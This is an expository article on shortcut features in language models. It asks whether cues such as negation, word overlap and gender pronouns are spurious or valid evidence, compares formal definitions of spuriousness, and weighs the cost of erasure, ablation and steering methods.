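# Shortcut Features That Are Also Valid Evidence, and the Cost of Removing Them from Language Models

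## Shortcuts, representations and the ways of editing them

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it predicted the right answer well in training, even though relying on it fails in some cases that matter. Language models learn many shortcuts, such as negation words, words that two sentences share, and pronouns that reveal a person's gender. Researchers have developed several methods for removing such features from a model. But many of these features are also good evidence, and the word "not" is probably the best-known example.

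"The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" because of the word "not". Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use this pair in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* to show that nobody can determine the label without knowing whether the word is there. In another pair, from the dataset that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, one sentence mentions 8 million in relief in the form of emergency housing, and the other adds that the money "was still not enough to solve the problem". The second sentence may or may not be true given the first, so a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets a "not" gets this pair wrong.

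A developer who notices the error on the housing pair might conclude that negation is a shortcut and remove it from the model. The model would then lose what it needs for the differential pair. The same question applies to any feature that counts as a shortcut, namely what else the model loses when someone removes it.

### Natural language inference and its artifacts

Both pairs belong to natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true given another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. Researchers adopted NLI as a general test of language understanding because doing it well requires handling quantifiers, tense, belief, word order and negation.

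Much of the work uses two datasets. The Stanford corpus, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs, all with image captions as premises. Williams and colleagues built MultiNLI (MNLI) to cover text other than captions. Its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Only five genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set for those genres and a "mismatched" one for the other five. For both corpora, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label.

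Writing three sentences for every premise encourages habits. Asked for something untrue about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one SNLI worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, named the traces of such habits annotation artifacts and measured them with a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. Guessing the most frequent label would have given it about 35%. It reached 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. To find the responsible words, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label,

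$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would if they were independent. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" pointed strongly to contradiction, while "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. No single word explains much of the result, since even the most telling ones are fairly rare.

As early as 2014, Lai and Hockenmaier found that negation and word overlap predicted the labels of SICK, an older inference dataset, and by 2017 two groups had achieved state-of-the-art results on a story-completion test using only the endings. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) counts the link between negation and contradiction among the main catalysts of interest in spurious correlations in language. The link persists in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*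 (2026), where "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the top contradiction cues of a hypothesis-only model. Replacing crowd workers with language models does not help much either, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of artifact in hypotheses that the models wrote.

A hypothesis-only score combines cues that merely correlate with the label and cues that also affect a sentence's meaning. According to *HypoNLI* (2020), 85.2% of the hypotheses that contain the phrase "video games" are labeled contradiction. Mentioning video games doesn't make one sentence contradict another; presumably workers chose them when they wanted a scene that clashed with the photograph. The word "not" is also associated with contradiction, but it changes what the sentence claims. Joshi and colleagues draw this distinction between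 a film director's name in a review, which a reader could replace without changing the sentiment, and a negation word, which even an ideal reader has to use.

Gururangan and colleagues had already seen that deleting the training examples the hypothesis-only classifier gets right can cause problems. Some of these examples show valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal, and a model that never sees them may not learn those inferences. Deletion can also create a new artifact. Without the contradictions that contain "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and would become evidence against contradiction. The deleted examples are all correctly labeled, but the sample contains too many of some kinds of contradiction and too few of others.

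### How a correlation becomes a shortcut

Ordinary training makes a model exploit whatever correlations the sample contains. The procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. Every example has the same weight, so a rare kind of example contributes little to the total. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of the 206,175 examples in one MNLI training set (0.7%) are entailments whose hypotheses contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model could mislabel all of these and still have a training accuracy above 99% if it got everything else right.

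Word overlap works the same way. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right with the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can fit those examples by keeping the overlap rule and adding a second one about negation.

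To find out which rule a model had learned, McCoy and colleagues used templates to build HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The overlap rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the other half, such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge". Four models that scored well on MNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, mostly scored below 10% where the rules fail, while random guessing would give 50%. Stronger models do better but still make many errors. On the pairs that are not entailments, Joshi and colleagues measured 12.9% accuracy for a base-size BERT and 56.2% for the larger RoBERTa.

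MNLI's test set could not have revealed this, because it comes from the same distribution as the training data and contains the same correlations. Accuracy on such data is called in-distribution accuracy, while accuracy on systematically different data, such as HANS, is called out-of-distribution accuracy. A gap between the two is the usual sign of a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well in distribution and fails out of it. Their stock example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a similar case for text, a hypothetical classifier that infers diagnoses from medical records partly by their formatting. The formatting helps because it identifies the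 hospital, and some hospitals see more of the disease, but it doesn't help at a new hospital.

Failure out of distribution shows that a rule is bad, but not that the feature it uses is useless. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. They call texture an important attribute and blame the networks for treating it as the whole definition of the object. A "not" rule goes wrong in much the same way, by treating one relevant word as enough to decide the answer.

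Language models also make the opposite mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews evidence that they are often not sensitive enough to negation. It cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. Making a model less sensitive to "not" is therefore a questionable fix when it already responds too little to the word in other settings.

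### Activations, directions and features

Deleting a word from training data is straightforward, but a model in use has to read whatever text people give it, so many removal methods work on the model's internal state. A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this running total, called the residual stream, to a shared memory. The numbers at any point are the model's activations, and a feature in the internal sense is the part of the activations that encodes some property of the text.

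Most editing methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, so that moving the representation vector forward or backward along it makes the concept stronger or weaker. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of this linear representation hypothesis, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, on which nearly all are. Ideally, different directions are also at right angles, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. But real models represent more features than they have neurons by packing them into directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called superposition.

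The estimate of a direction can also be impure. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside the target. Suppose a researcher using NLI data computes a negation direction by averaging the activations for hypotheses with "not" and subtracting the average for those without. Because so many of the "not" hypotheses are contradictions, the direction would probably also contain some of what the model encodes about contradiction.

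The standard instrument for finding a concept is the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations $h$ as input and estimates the probability that the concept $z$ is present:

$$p(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. If the probe does well on new text, the concept is linearly readable and $w$ is a candidate for the concept's direction. Zhang and colleagues caution that high probe accuracy does not establish that the model uses the concept, and that a probe may sometimes learn the task by itself.

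A probe needs labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate small network, trained to rebuild activations out of a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it splits an activation vector $x$ into

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

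where each $v_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(x)$ says how active it is on this input, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The stock is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the number of entries in $x$. The leftover is not negligible: in the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on a small model, Pythia-70M, it accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. The directions also come without names. A person reads the texts on which a feature is most active and decides that it stands for negation, say, or for female pronouns, and that judgement can be wrong or too narrow.

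### Erasure, ablation and steering

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a given class of predictors, usually linear ones, cannot recover the concept from them. *LEACE* (2023) does this for linear predictors and changes the activations as little as possible, to preserve the other information in them.

Ablation sets an internal feature, such as a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, to zero or to its average value. Researchers use ablation to test whether the feature affects an output or to prevent that effect.

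Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the concept $v$ represents and a negative one to weaken it. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Weights to Activations* that the model's weights stay the same, so the change is easy to undo.

In their basic forms, these edits work the same way whether or not the feature is good evidence in a given sentence, so an edit that suppresses negation for the housing pair also suppresses it for the differential pair.

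### Bias in Bios

Several experiments on removal use the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The biographies come from a large crawl of the web, and each opens with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The occupation label is taken from that opening sentence, and a binary gender label is taken from the pronouns. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the text. For example, it should predict "nurse" from "She graduated from Lehigh University" and a few lines about experience in patient support and diabetes.

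Gender differs from negation as a cue because changing "she" to "he" does not change a person's occupation. But some occupations in these data, including nursing and software engineering, are strongly unbalanced between men and women, so a pronoun carries information about the likely job, and ERM will use it. The main objection is fairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if a classifier recognizes members of an underrepresented gender less often, they make up an even smaller share of the people it correctly identifies than of the occupation. Suppose women make up 20% of surgeons, and a classifier recognizes 60% of the female surgeons and 75% of the male ones. Women are then about 17% of the surgeons it correctly identifies.

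The simplest countermeasure is to delete first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this "scrubbing" narrowed the gaps in recognition between men and women and barely changed overall accuracy. Significant gaps remained because other words still indicate gender.

Marks and colleagues built a harder test from the same data. Their ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession both predict the label perfectly. Their balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so testing on it shows which cue a classifier has used. The perfect correlation in the ambiguous set comes from the sampling. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) notes that professors in the full dataset are relatively well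 balanced between men and women. A pronoun there is therefore much weaker evidence of whether someone is a professor than it is in the ambiguous set.

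## Three definitions of a spurious feature

Statisticians call a correlation between two variables spurious when it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 65 papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, no human would use it, or using it was harmful.

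Often, only some of these objections apply to a given feature. The word "not" is relevant to whether one sentence contradicts another, and humans use it to judge this, but a rule based on it alone fails on new data. A pronoun in a biography may predict an occupation well, but the objection is that using it harms people. Even the statistical definition covers some useful features. Bell and Wang point out that tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

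Some formal definitions don't allow for mixed cases. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, which doesn't cover a word that is good evidence in some sentences and misleading in others. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature must add information about the target in training but none in deployment. If the core feature is everything else in the two sentences, "not" isn't spurious by this test, because it still adds information in deployment. The debate about language has mostly centered on three other definitions, which treat "not" quite differently.

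### Any single word that predicts the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose the broadest of them. In a language-understanding task, they argue, every correlation between a single simple feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \quad \text{for every feature } x_i \text{ and label } y,$$

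where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. In a task with two labels, positive and negative, reviews that contain "amazing" would have to be positive exactly half the time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of a sentence comes from combining many pieces, and each piece on its own says little about the meaning of the whole.
2. Any word can appear in a context that cancels or reverses its usual contribution, for example through negation, metaphor or sarcasm. A competent speaker therefore doesn't judge a text by one word.
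3. If one word predicts the label in a dataset anyway, this reflects how often people use the word in such texts, or how someone collected them. It does not reflect how words combine.
4. A dataset that is meant to measure understanding should not let a model find the answer without combining words.
5. So in such a dataset, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious.

The first two premises show that no single word determines the label, but not that both labels should be equally likely given any one word. "Amazing" could appear in a sarcastic or negated phrase in one review out of ten and still point to the right label in the other nine, so the argument also needs premise 4, which is about how to design tests. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Their definition is therefore a reasonable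 standard for a benchmark, but a weak reason to stop a model from using a word when people will run the model on ordinary text.

They also model how artifacts arise. Suppose people draw examples from a perfectly balanced distribution, but whenever feature $x_i$ occurs with the negative label, they throw the example back with probability $r_i$ and draw again. Among the examples they keep that contain the feature, the positive share is

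$$p(\text{positive} \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}.$$

If they throw back half of the negative reviews that contain "amazing", two thirds of the remaining "amazing" reviews are positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. The test for it compares the observed share $\hat{p}$ with the expected share $p_0$ over $n$ occurrences:

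$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0) / n}}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.5$, a share of 55% gives $z = 1$ for a word that occurs 100 times, which is well within chance. The same share gives $z = 10$ for a word that occurs 10,000 times. Very common words can therefore fail the test because of small imbalances. In SNLI, the inference dataset built on image captions, "for" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label.

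Models do pick up these weaker links. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it with the 50 that had the weakest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words. Single-word inputs are very unlike anything in SNLI, and they caution that the model may treat the same words differently in context.

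In a second dataset, the task is to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it, and the single feature is the pair of verb and preposition. For "have" and "of", the answer is almost always the noun. In a footnote, they exempt this pair from their list of artifacts because English grammar nearly fixes the answer. But the pair still meets their definition, which depends only on whether the correlation exists, not on why.

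Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words removes too little, while extending the balancing to longer phrases can remove too much. In a training set of four examples, suppose "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can still memorize the two-word phrases, conclude that "very good" means positive, and get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, and the same approach could be extended to triples and longer combinations. But once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the data predicts the label, and no model can learn the task. They leave open whether a useful point exists between these extremes.

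### Predictions that should not change

Another approach asks what happens when someone edits the feature. Testers of a sentiment classifier might change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and check that the prediction stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let $Z$ be some information that should not influence the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ requires the predictor, $f$, to give the same output whichever value $Z$ takes:

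$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z',$$

apart from cases of probability zero. This is a condition on the predictor's output. It leaves open whether the true label would change along with $Z$. Somebody has to decide beforehand what belongs in $Z$, and Veitch and colleagues say plainly that this is a judgement for each analyst and each application. Using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's rating, for instance, may or may not be reasonable.

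Their theory also shows when invariance costs something. Suppose the task is to predict how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, and $Z$ is the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and readers find detail helpful. An invariant predictor has to ignore whatever part of the detail comes from enthusiasm. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a predictor excludes the part of the text that $Z$ influences and that in turn influences the label, even if that part is useful in every domain. The loss disappears if the association is what they call purely spurious:

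$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp},\, Z.$$

Here $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence. The formula means that, given this part and $Z$, the rest of the text provides no more information about the label $Y$. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance across domains.

Veitch and colleagues used negation in natural language inference as a test case, although it does not look purely spurious. They fine-tuned BERT on the inference dataset MNLI and penalized differences between its predictions for pairs with negation words and pairs with the same label but no negation words. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation rose considerably, and overall accuracy fell only slightly. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label.

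The experiment supports making a model equally accurate on negated and other sentences, which is compatible with using the word "not". It doesn't show that the model should be invariant to the word, because the penalty enforces a weaker condition than counterfactual invariance. For a reader who always gives the correct label, the penalty is zero, since the answers to pairs with the same label are identical with and without negation. But this reader violates counterfactual invariance by changing the answer whenever inserting "not" changes the label.

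### A grammar that separates the two conditions

A feature can violate either of these conditions while satisfying the other. Jacob Eisenstein demonstrates this in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a toy grammar for one-sentence restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb phrase ("is" or "isn't"), and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

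A parameter $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 sets the correlation between subject and sentiment. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, while negative pizza sentences and positive sushi sentences each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so 80% of the pizza sentences are positive. If the subject word always names the food correctly, "pizza" predicts the label on its own and is spurious by Gardner's definition. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, so a correct predictor can be invariant to the replacement.

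For the converse, let $\beta_+$ be the share of positive sentences that use a plain verb with a positive adjective ("is delicious"). The remaining positive sentences negate a negative adjective ("isn't disappointing"). Likewise, let $\beta_-$ be the share of negative sentences with a plain verb and a negative adjective. If both shares are one half and $\alpha$ is zero, the four combinations are equally common:

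| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | positive | negative |
| "isn't" | negative | positive |

Half of the sentences with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of the sentences with "delicious". Neither word alone predicts the label, so the data satisfy Gardner's condition. But swapping either word for its opposite always flips the sentiment, so a predictor invariant to either word will be wrong half the time.

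The balanced case is also very unlikely in practice. Suppose writers use negation in 10% of positive and 10% of negative sentences. Negation is then uninformative, but 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. To make the adjective uninformative too, writers would have to negate half of their sentences. Eisenstein concludes that correlations between words and labels are nearly unavoidable in language and that finding the dangerous ones requires knowledge of the task. He adds that neither condition explains why so many researchers worry about negation but not adjectives, since the two behave identically in the grammar.

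### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues, whose differential pair opened this discussion of negation, ask about the label itself. They borrow two quantities from the theory of causation. Write $X_i$ for the feature, $X_{-i}$ for the rest of the input, and $Y(X_i = x_i)$ for the label the example would have if someone set the feature to $x_i$. The probability of necessity is

$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y = y\big).$$

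It applies to an example that has both the feature and the label, and gives the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is

$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y \neq y\big).$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to an example that has neither the feature nor the label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Averaging over the relevant examples gives one probability of necessity (PN) and one PS for the feature. The feature's spuriousness is $1 - \mathrm{PS}$.

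The following counts are invented and serve only to show the calculation for "not" and the contradiction label.

| Starting pairs (invented) | Number | Edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions with "not" | 10 | Replace "not" | 8 are no longer contradictions |
| Entailments without "not" | 10 | Insert "not" | 9 become contradictions |
| Neutral pairs without "not" | 10 | Insert "not" | None become contradictions |

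PN is 8/10, or 0.8. PS uses the 20 pairs that have neither the word nor the label, so it is 9/20, or 0.45, and the spuriousness is 0.55. The invented outcomes follow the logic of negation: a premise that establishes a claim contradicts the claim's negation, but a premise that leaves the claim open also leaves its negation open. PS therefore depends on the mix of examples. With three neutral pairs for every entailment, it would fall to about 0.23, even though "not" would still mean the same thing.

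For real data, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature with other text that fitted the sentence, then labelled 20 of the results themselves. They estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they had added to MNLI sentences as an artificial shortcut. Twenty examples are too few to rank negation above overlap, but both are clearly above the exclamation marks. They did not use this method to estimate PS, which they classified as low from knowledge of the task.

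On these grounds they divide spurious features into two kinds. Irrelevant features have low PN and low PS, and a model should ignore them. Necessary features have high PN and low PS, and a model should use them together with other information. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies the same two quantities to models' explanations of their own decisions. It compares the order in which a model lists its three main reasons with the effects of editing them. In a task about recommending advisors, Sonnet 5's ordering had a correlation of 0.57 with measured necessity but only 0.27 with measured sufficiency.

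### "Titanic", "not" and word overlap

The three definitions give the following results for features that researchers often call spurious.

| Feature | Does it predict the label alone? | Can a correct predictor be invariant to it? | PN and PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Titanic" in a film review | Yes, if most reviews of the film are positive | Yes, with rare exceptions | Both about 0 |
| "Not" in a hypothesis | Yes, it points to contradiction | No | PN high, PS limited |
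| Word overlap between premise and hypothesis | Yes, it points to entailment | Usually not, if changing it changes the content | PN high, PS limited |

"Titanic" is the easy case. Search engines may return mostly positive reviews of famous films, which links the title to positive sentiment, but replacing it with another title doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. Context can matter even here. Joshi and colleagues mention a reviewer who writes that a film was on a similar level to *Titanic*. Replacing *Titanic* with a notorious flop would turn that praise into an insult.

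Gardner's definition counts "not" as spurious even though the word changes what a sentence claims, and counterfactual invariance would require a model to get many sentences containing it wrong. The word's high average PN explains why, but it does not mean that the word matters every time. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the contradiction comes from "angrily" and remains without "not". The correlation in the training data comes partly from the word's meaning and partly from the crowd workers' habits, as Joshi and colleagues note, so deleting the word to remove the effect of those habits also removes its meaning.

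Word overlap is more complicated because it is a relation between two sentences. Joshi and colleagues start from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which is an entailment. They then reduce the overlap by changing one word of the hypothesis at a time:

- "The teacher paid the doctor" is neutral.
- "The actor liked the doctor" is neutral.
- "The actor paid the guard" is neutral.
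- "An actor paid the doctor" is still an entailment.

A random replacement is much more likely to name a different person or action than to be a near-synonym, so they conclude that overlap has a high PN for entailment. Overlap is not sufficient, since "The doctor paid the actor" has just as much overlap and does not follow. The argument's weak point is that each of the first three edits changes both the overlap and the content of the claim. Removing "not" from a sentence leaves the other words in place, but lowering the overlap between two sentences always means changing some of their words.

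An obvious objection to $1 - \mathrm{PS}$ is that it makes nearly every feature spurious. Even "The movie is brilliant" doesn't guarantee a positive review, because the next words could be "according to the director's mother". Under Joshi and colleagues' definition, a feature is free of spuriousness only if it produces the label in every context, and they concede that perhaps no feature in language does. They suggest treating a feature with low spuriousness as not spurious in practice.

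This answer works only if calling a feature "spurious" doesn't imply that it should be removed. A spuriousness of 0.55 is a good reason not to let "not" decide the label alone, much as Gardner's first two premises imply, but it isn't a reason to hide the word from the model. The case for keeping a feature rests on PN, which does distinguish "not" from "Titanic". However, averaged PN and PS don't show when a feature matters, and a model that keeps "not" has to distinguish the sentences where the word changes the label from those where it doesn't.

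### Context-dependent validity

A feature has context-dependent validity if its relation to the label changes with the context, but is stable once the relevant context is taken into account. To make this precise, let $c$ be a context and compare the probability of the label with and without the feature:

$$\Delta(c) = p(y \mid \text{feature},\, c) - p(y \mid \text{no feature},\, c).$$

The feature has context-dependent validity if $\Delta(c)$ differs between contexts, and if both probabilities in each context stay the same across data sources. The first requirement excludes features that never matter, such as the exclamation marks, for which $\Delta(c)$ is always zero. The second excludes features whose effect changes in ways the context does not explain.

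For "not" and the contradiction label, the relevant context is how the premise relates to the hypothesis with "not" removed. We assume that "not" negates the whole hypothesis.

| Premise and hypothesis without "not" | With "not" | $\Delta(c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Contradiction | +1 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | −1 |

The differential pair belongs in the top row. If the differential compounds to a hefty sum, it will grow, so the claim that it will not grow is a contradiction. The pair about emergency housing belongs in the middle row, because the premise doesn't establish whether the money was enough. A model that has learned "not means contradiction" treats every pair containing "not" as if it belonged in the top row. The table applies to both telephone conversations and image captions, although how often each row occurs may differ between them.

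World knowledge often works the same way. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the question of who is president of the United States. Without context, the sensible answer in 2022 was Joe Biden. If the question is about 2019, the answer is Donald Trump, and if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*, it is Josiah Bartlet. They argue that a reader needs a default when context is missing, and that a perfectly balanced dataset would prevent a model from learning any. Joe Biden is no longer the correct default, but he is still the correct answer when the question is about 2022.

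If $c$ can be the entire text, almost any word that affects the label will pass the definition's test, because a complete text usually has one correct label. The definition is therefore useful only if the contexts are recurring categories that a model could learn to recognize, like the three rows of the table. It also covers only whether a feature is reliable, not whether a system should use it. Within one country and decade, a pronoun may have a stable statistical relation to nursing, even though changing the pronoun would not change anyone's job. A hiring system may well still be wrong to use that relation.

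### Is word overlap a shortcut or a requirement?

Word overlap is the hardest case for these distinctions, because careful researchers have reached opposite conclusions about it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated system for finding shortcuts and lists word overlap as one of the shortcuts in MNLI. Joshi and colleagues hold that even a correct reader needs to use word overlap.

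The system, also called UNMASK, starts from a purely statistical definition. An attribute $a$ is spuriously correlated with label $y$ if $P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$ in the training data. This is close to Gardner's condition and just as broad. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives examples without their labels and generates short programs that test for surface patterns, such as whether two sentences share more than two words. The system keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, discards any that are too common or too weak, and selects the ten with the best scores. Three of the ten for MNLI are versions of word overlap, and one is the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis.

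The broadest version, more than two shared words, holds for 88.5% of the entailment pairs. But only 39% of the pairs with the pattern are entailments, compared with a third of all pairs in the sample. These figures imply that about three quarters of all the pairs have the pattern, so it is a weak clue. Ravuru and Srivastava discard patterns that cover more than 90% of the examples with a label, because such patterns may be part of what the label means. If this pattern had covered slightly more than 90% of the entailment pairs, they would have discarded it as possibly part of the definition of entailment instead of counting it as a shortcut.

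UNMASK then tests whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If the classifier's confidence drops, it was relying on the pattern. Removing the broadest overlap pattern lowered the predicted probability of entailment by an average of 15 percentage points. Because the rewriting also removes other patterns that occur with it, this drop is an upper bound on the effect of that pattern alone. A human reviewer checked 50 of the inference rewrites and found that 45 clearly kept their label.

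This is good evidence that the classifiers rely too much on overlap, since their confidence fell even though the correct answer stayed the same. It can't show that the label is independent of overlap, because the system accepts only rewrites that keep the label. The test therefore excludes any sentence from which a pattern can't be removed without changing the label. Joshi and colleagues don't filter rewrites this way. They replace words first and then check whether the label has changed, which is the right order for measuring PN.

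Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless assert that overlap and negation are "logically independent of the inference relation", but say that sentiment words are what sentiment analysis measures. UNMASK also flagged patterns built on words such as "superb" and "excellent" in film reviews, and they use this difference to explain why removing those patterns hardly changed the classifier's predictions.

The assertion is wrong for negation, as the differential pair shows. One of the paper's own examples helps explain how the test can seem to support it. The premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis says that neither may, because "no one" knows the style. The rewritten hypothesis says the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". UNMASK's list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot", so the program records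 that the negation is gone, although the sentence is as negative as before. A change in the classifier's prediction would show that it depends on particular word forms, but a reader of either version still has to understand the negation.

The case for calling word overlap spurious is stronger. Two more rewrites of "The actor paid the doctor", with the same premise as before, show why. "The performer paid the physician" shares fewer words with the premise but still follows from it, while "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from the premise but does not follow. The label depends on whether the same people play the same parts in the same event. The number of shared words is only an indicator of that, and a reader with a good vocabulary could do without it. Joshi and colleagues' replacements show that changing a shared word usually changes the event, which is somewhat different from showing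 that overlap itself is necessary.

If a model represents the count separately from the match in meaning, one could remove the count with little loss of accuracy, but there are signs that models often don't separate the two. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the erasure method LEACE to remove the features that their test had confirmed, BERT lost about 15 points of accuracy on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues also found a large loss when they erased overlap from a model's representation. By contrast, a training method that gave less weight to examples solvable with the shortcuts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test of misleading overlap, from 52% to 65%, and kept its accuracy on MNLI within 1.2 points of the original.

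## Invariance across environments as the test

Measuring necessity and sufficiency requires editing sentences one by one and judging what happens to the label. Another way to test a feature is to check whether its relation to the label is the same across several sources of data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this comparison into a training method of the same name (IRM). In their example, 80% of the cow photographs from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. Grass predicts "cow" well in both, but the strength of the link varies, so they would discard grass and keep the shape of the animal.

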